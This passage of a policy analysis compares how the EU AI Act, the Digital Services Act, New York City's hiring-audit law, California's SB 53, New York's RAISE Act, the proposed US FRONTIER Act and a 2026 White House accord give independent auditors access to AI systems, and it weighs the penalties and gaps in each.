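Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and ask for source code. Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as giving a misleading answer.

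The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. These experts are the closest thing the Act has to auditors of general-purpose models, but they work on the Commission's behalf, so an organization such as METR could not use Article 92 to demand access for its own investigation. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect for new models. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

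### What a certifying body can inspect

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or identify people by their faces. For some of these, an outside organisation called a notified body has to certify the system before the company can sell it. Annex VII of the Act sets out what that body can inspect, in stages:

1. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
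2. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests itself.
3. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters.

After certification, the notified body periodically audits the company's quality management system and can visit the premises where the company designs and tests the AI system.

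This right is strong because an independent organisation holds it and can go beyond what the company offers. It also addresses part of the industry's concern about secrets, since the notified body can access the model's parameters only after showing that less intrusive methods were insufficient. A company that gives a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

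However, the right covers few systems. Companies can do their own certification for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring software. The Act requires an outside certifier mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

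### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act does not give outside evaluators of general-purpose models any comparable right. The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly makes up for this. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models, in addition to internal testing.

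The code is unusually specific about what evaluators need. It calls for access, as appropriate, to the model's activations, gradients, word probabilities and chain of thought, and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training data and past test results. With all this, an evaluator could check most of the seven assumptions behind the claim about the network.

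A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. The second is when it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but the company decides who is qualified, and an evaluator it rejects has no right to the work.

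Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go further on outside evaluators, since the Act requires companies to test their models but not to hire outsiders to do it. Companies that don't sign must still answer the Commission's demands under Articles 91 and 92, so refusing mostly reduces what independent evaluators see.

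### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors their own right to information. This right applies to audits of online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. These platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 37, they must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, orally or in writing. They must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

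A Commission regulation adopted in October 2023 requires the platform to describe its internal controls to the auditors before they start testing, and then to give them access to the staff and computer systems they need. The auditors have to reach each conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, which means a high level but not certainty. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

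Article 37 also requires auditors to explain in their report why they could not examine something or reach an opinion on it. Suppose a platform claims that it reviews most complaints about illegal posts within a day, but has deleted its records for March. The auditors have to find other evidence, such as the emails that the platform sent to the people who complained, rather than assume that March was like the other months. If they can't find enough, they have to report that they could not reach a conclusion, so that readers don't assume the platform passed.

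The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to limit its criticism. To limit this influence, the law bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor also cannot provide the platform with related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. They may remove confidential information from the public version, but must send the Commission the complete report and their reasons for the cuts.

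A platform that breaches Article 37 risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Giving the Commission itself incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to 1%. The law has no separate penalty for misleading an auditor, so the Commission would have to argue that the misleading answers broke the duty to cooperate. The Commission has punished restrictions on other outsiders' access before, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

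These audits check whether a platform meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to the public. A chatbot's search function can fall under the law if it has enough users. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT search in 2025. But an audit of that service would not have to check whether the underlying model could break into a company network.

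### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but gives the auditor no right to information. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on using an automated tool to make or substantially assist certain hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

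The audit consists mostly of dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a very low ratio can still satisfy the audit requirement.

The ratio can mislead if many applicants did not state their sex or race. Suppose the tool also assessed 150 men and 150 women whose sex the employer did not record, and selected 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Across all 500 applicants, the tool selected 150 of 250 men and 90 of 250 women, so the true ratio is 0.60. The auditor would still report 0.75. The city's rules require the summary to give the number of applicants in the unknown category, here 300, so readers can see how many the ratio leaves out.

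The law imposes duties on employers and employment agencies, but the software company that sold them the tool often holds the data. Neither the employer nor the vendor has to answer an auditor's questions. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), based on interviews with 16 people working in or around these audits, found that auditors had practical difficulty getting data from both.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not influence decisions enough to count. Because each employer makes that judgement itself, an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Auditors face the same problem when a developer says nothing about a test.

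The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has assessed them. An employer can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A vendor faces no penalty for giving an auditor incomplete data.

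### California and New York State

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe the kind of material they removed, justify the redactions, and keep the original for five years.

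SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer could comply by truthfully stating that no outside evaluator was involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In 2024, the state's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits with access to unredacted material, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

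SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report, because the law defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The outside investigators therefore had to rely on the terms OpenAI had agreed to, which limited them to seven questions settled in advance and let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

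New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law and covers developers of a similar size. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also gives independent auditors no right of access.

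### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would change this. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, six representatives from both parties introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. An earlier discussion draft also included a third-party audit. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release.

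The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create two kinds of outside examination. The first is an annual compliance audit, which would check whether any "large" developer follows its own safety framework. A developer is "large" if, over the past three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The second applies only to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. A licensed "independent verification organization" would assess whether such a company's framework and practices are adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

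Developers would have to give both kinds of auditor access to the records, systems, staff and unredacted material reasonably necessary for their work. A developer could require auditors to read documents on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Both powers would be limited, more so in the second kind of audit. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day of refusal would count as a new violation.

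The verification organisation would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the government's copy by commenting first. Each report would have to describe any material limit on the organisation's access. If Apollo had been assessing OpenAI under these rules, it could have asked for the staff conversations and records it needed, and reported any refusal to a regulator with the power to act on it.

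The text also addresses the kind of dispute that followed METR's November assessment. Developers could redact the public version of a report to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to justify the redactions. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have 30 days to review it. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report. Journalists and researchers could not start a review.

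### Weaknesses in the bill

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has several gaps that could leave disclosure incomplete. A very large developer has to grant access "upon request", so a verification organisation that has never heard of the other team's 6 successful break-ins would learn of them only if its request were broad enough to cover them. The bill does not require the developer to sign a statement that it has disclosed everything relevant, as managers do in a financial audit. The verification organisation has to certify that its own report omits nothing material, but it cannot know this if the developer has hidden something from it.

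The rules on honesty are also narrower than the rules on access. The bill penalises developers for knowingly conveying a false impression in the reports they publish with new models, and for material omissions in their replies to an assessment. It has no specific penalty for misleading answers to an auditor's questions. The government could perhaps argue that such an answer denied the auditor access to information, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle whether developers can be penalised for it.

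The report from the simpler compliance audit must describe the information the auditor reviewed, but not the information the developer refused to provide. A reader could learn that the auditor read 40 incident reports but not that it asked for 60. Copying the other kind of audit's requirement to report refusals would close this gap.

Another weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms made it possible to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, nevertheless describes the thresholds as adjustable, so that they reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

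A licensed organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations could take the risk, since one successful claim might bankrupt them. But immunity also removes one reason to be careful. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the government to revoke the licence of an organisation whose verified models turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. This gives the organisation a strong incentive to put problems in writing, even though the developer is paying for the work.

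If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, large developers would have until January 2028 to hire their first compliance auditor. Very large developers would have a year from the date the government first licensed an organisation with room for new clients, so that duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### The White House accord

For now, the US government relies on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would work with developers of certain frontier models, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported that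 the White House planned to show that framework only to participating companies. The government does the testing in these arrangements, and outsiders cannot easily check what it asks to see.

The accord of September 29, 2026, creates no new legal duties. Donald Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

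As Mascellino describes them, none of the four parts specifies what a company must show its auditor. A company could provide full access to its monitoring systems or just a slide presentation, and in either case say it had kept its promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also a commentary from inside the industry, argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

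On December 3, the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports these dates:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

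The deadlines are in an odd order, because each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor will presumably use. The board committee may then review compliance on the day the standards are due, before any auditor could have tested whether the controls work. Stan notes that the companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline in the table without giving its auditor any documents.

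The wording has also changed. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model could require continuous access to its transcripts and training, while assessing controls might require a few weeks with policies and test records. An auditor negotiating a contract in December would need to know which of these the company wanted.

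Evaluators have proposed terms that could fill some of these gaps. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published 11 days before the accord. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods and the nature of their access. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, and for evaluators to be able to report where they disagree. A company could write these conditions into its contract without waiting for Congress.

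### The industry's objections

Companies resist wider access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used even ordinary interface access to extract training data from models, copy their abilities and get around their safeguards. These risks are real and justify securing an auditor's access, but they are a poor reason to give an auditor less access than a customer, since any customer with an account can already attempt such attacks. Deeper access does carry extra risk, as METR's security incidents show. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting developers keep sensitive material on their premises, and the EU does so for high-risk systems by making access to the model a last resort.

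Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Desai warns that smaller firms may not be able to afford an expensive process, which would leave gaps in the market. The bill's sponsors reply that the bill covers only a handful of companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says it leaves out "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem".

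The figures mostly support Franklin. At the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range for a basic audit, three annual audits would cost $1.8 million. That is 0.18% of the $1 billion a company must spend on AI over three years to count as large under the bill. For a company with only $50 million in revenue over the same period, the audits would cost 3.6% of revenue, but the company would still be spending 20 times its revenue on AI. These estimates exclude the time the company's own staff would spend on the audits.

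Another objection is that rules would slow innovation and companies can police themselves. Trump said in September that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aimed to balance regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

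Self-policing can work when a company's own interests give it enough reason to look for and fix faults. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in even though California law did not require a report. But under a voluntary system, the public learns most about the companies that choose to be open. A right of access matters more for companies that would rather withhold information, and the accord gives auditors no way to deal with them.

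Another fair objection is that laws could demand audits before anyone knows how to do them well. New York City's experience supports this concern, since few audits were published under its law and enforcement was weak. But waiting for better audit methods would not have fixed the law's main faults: employers could decide for themselves whether it applied, auditors had no right to data, and the city rarely checked.

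### Which laws give an auditor a right of access?

The maximum penalties differ widely. A company with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the AI Act for misleading the Commission about a general-purpose model, and up to $3 billion under the Digital Services Act for obstructing an audit. Refusing an auditor for a year under the FRONTIER Act could cost $365 million, if courts treated the refusal as one continuing violation. An employer that used an unaudited hiring tool in New York City every day for a year would owe at most about $550,000 for that use.

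The table separates laws that let an independent auditor demand information from those that require only documents for a government or honest public statements.

| Law or agreement | Who can demand information | Does an independent auditor have a right of access? | Maximum penalty for missing or misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission, and national authorities for technical documentation | No, only experts whom the Commission appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
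| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Notified bodies and national authorities | Yes, but only where the Act requires outside certification | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators whom the company has chosen | No, but signatories promise them access | None of its own |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform's auditor and the Commission | Yes | 6% of turnover for obstructing an auditor, 1% for misleading the Commission |
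| New York City Local Law 144 | The city can enforce the duty to have an audit | No | $1,500 per violation, and none for misleading the auditor |
| California SB 53 | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state receives incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Auditors, verification organisations and the federal government | Yes | $1 million per violation per day for refusing access, with no specific penalty for misleading an auditor |
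| White House accord | Nobody | No | None |
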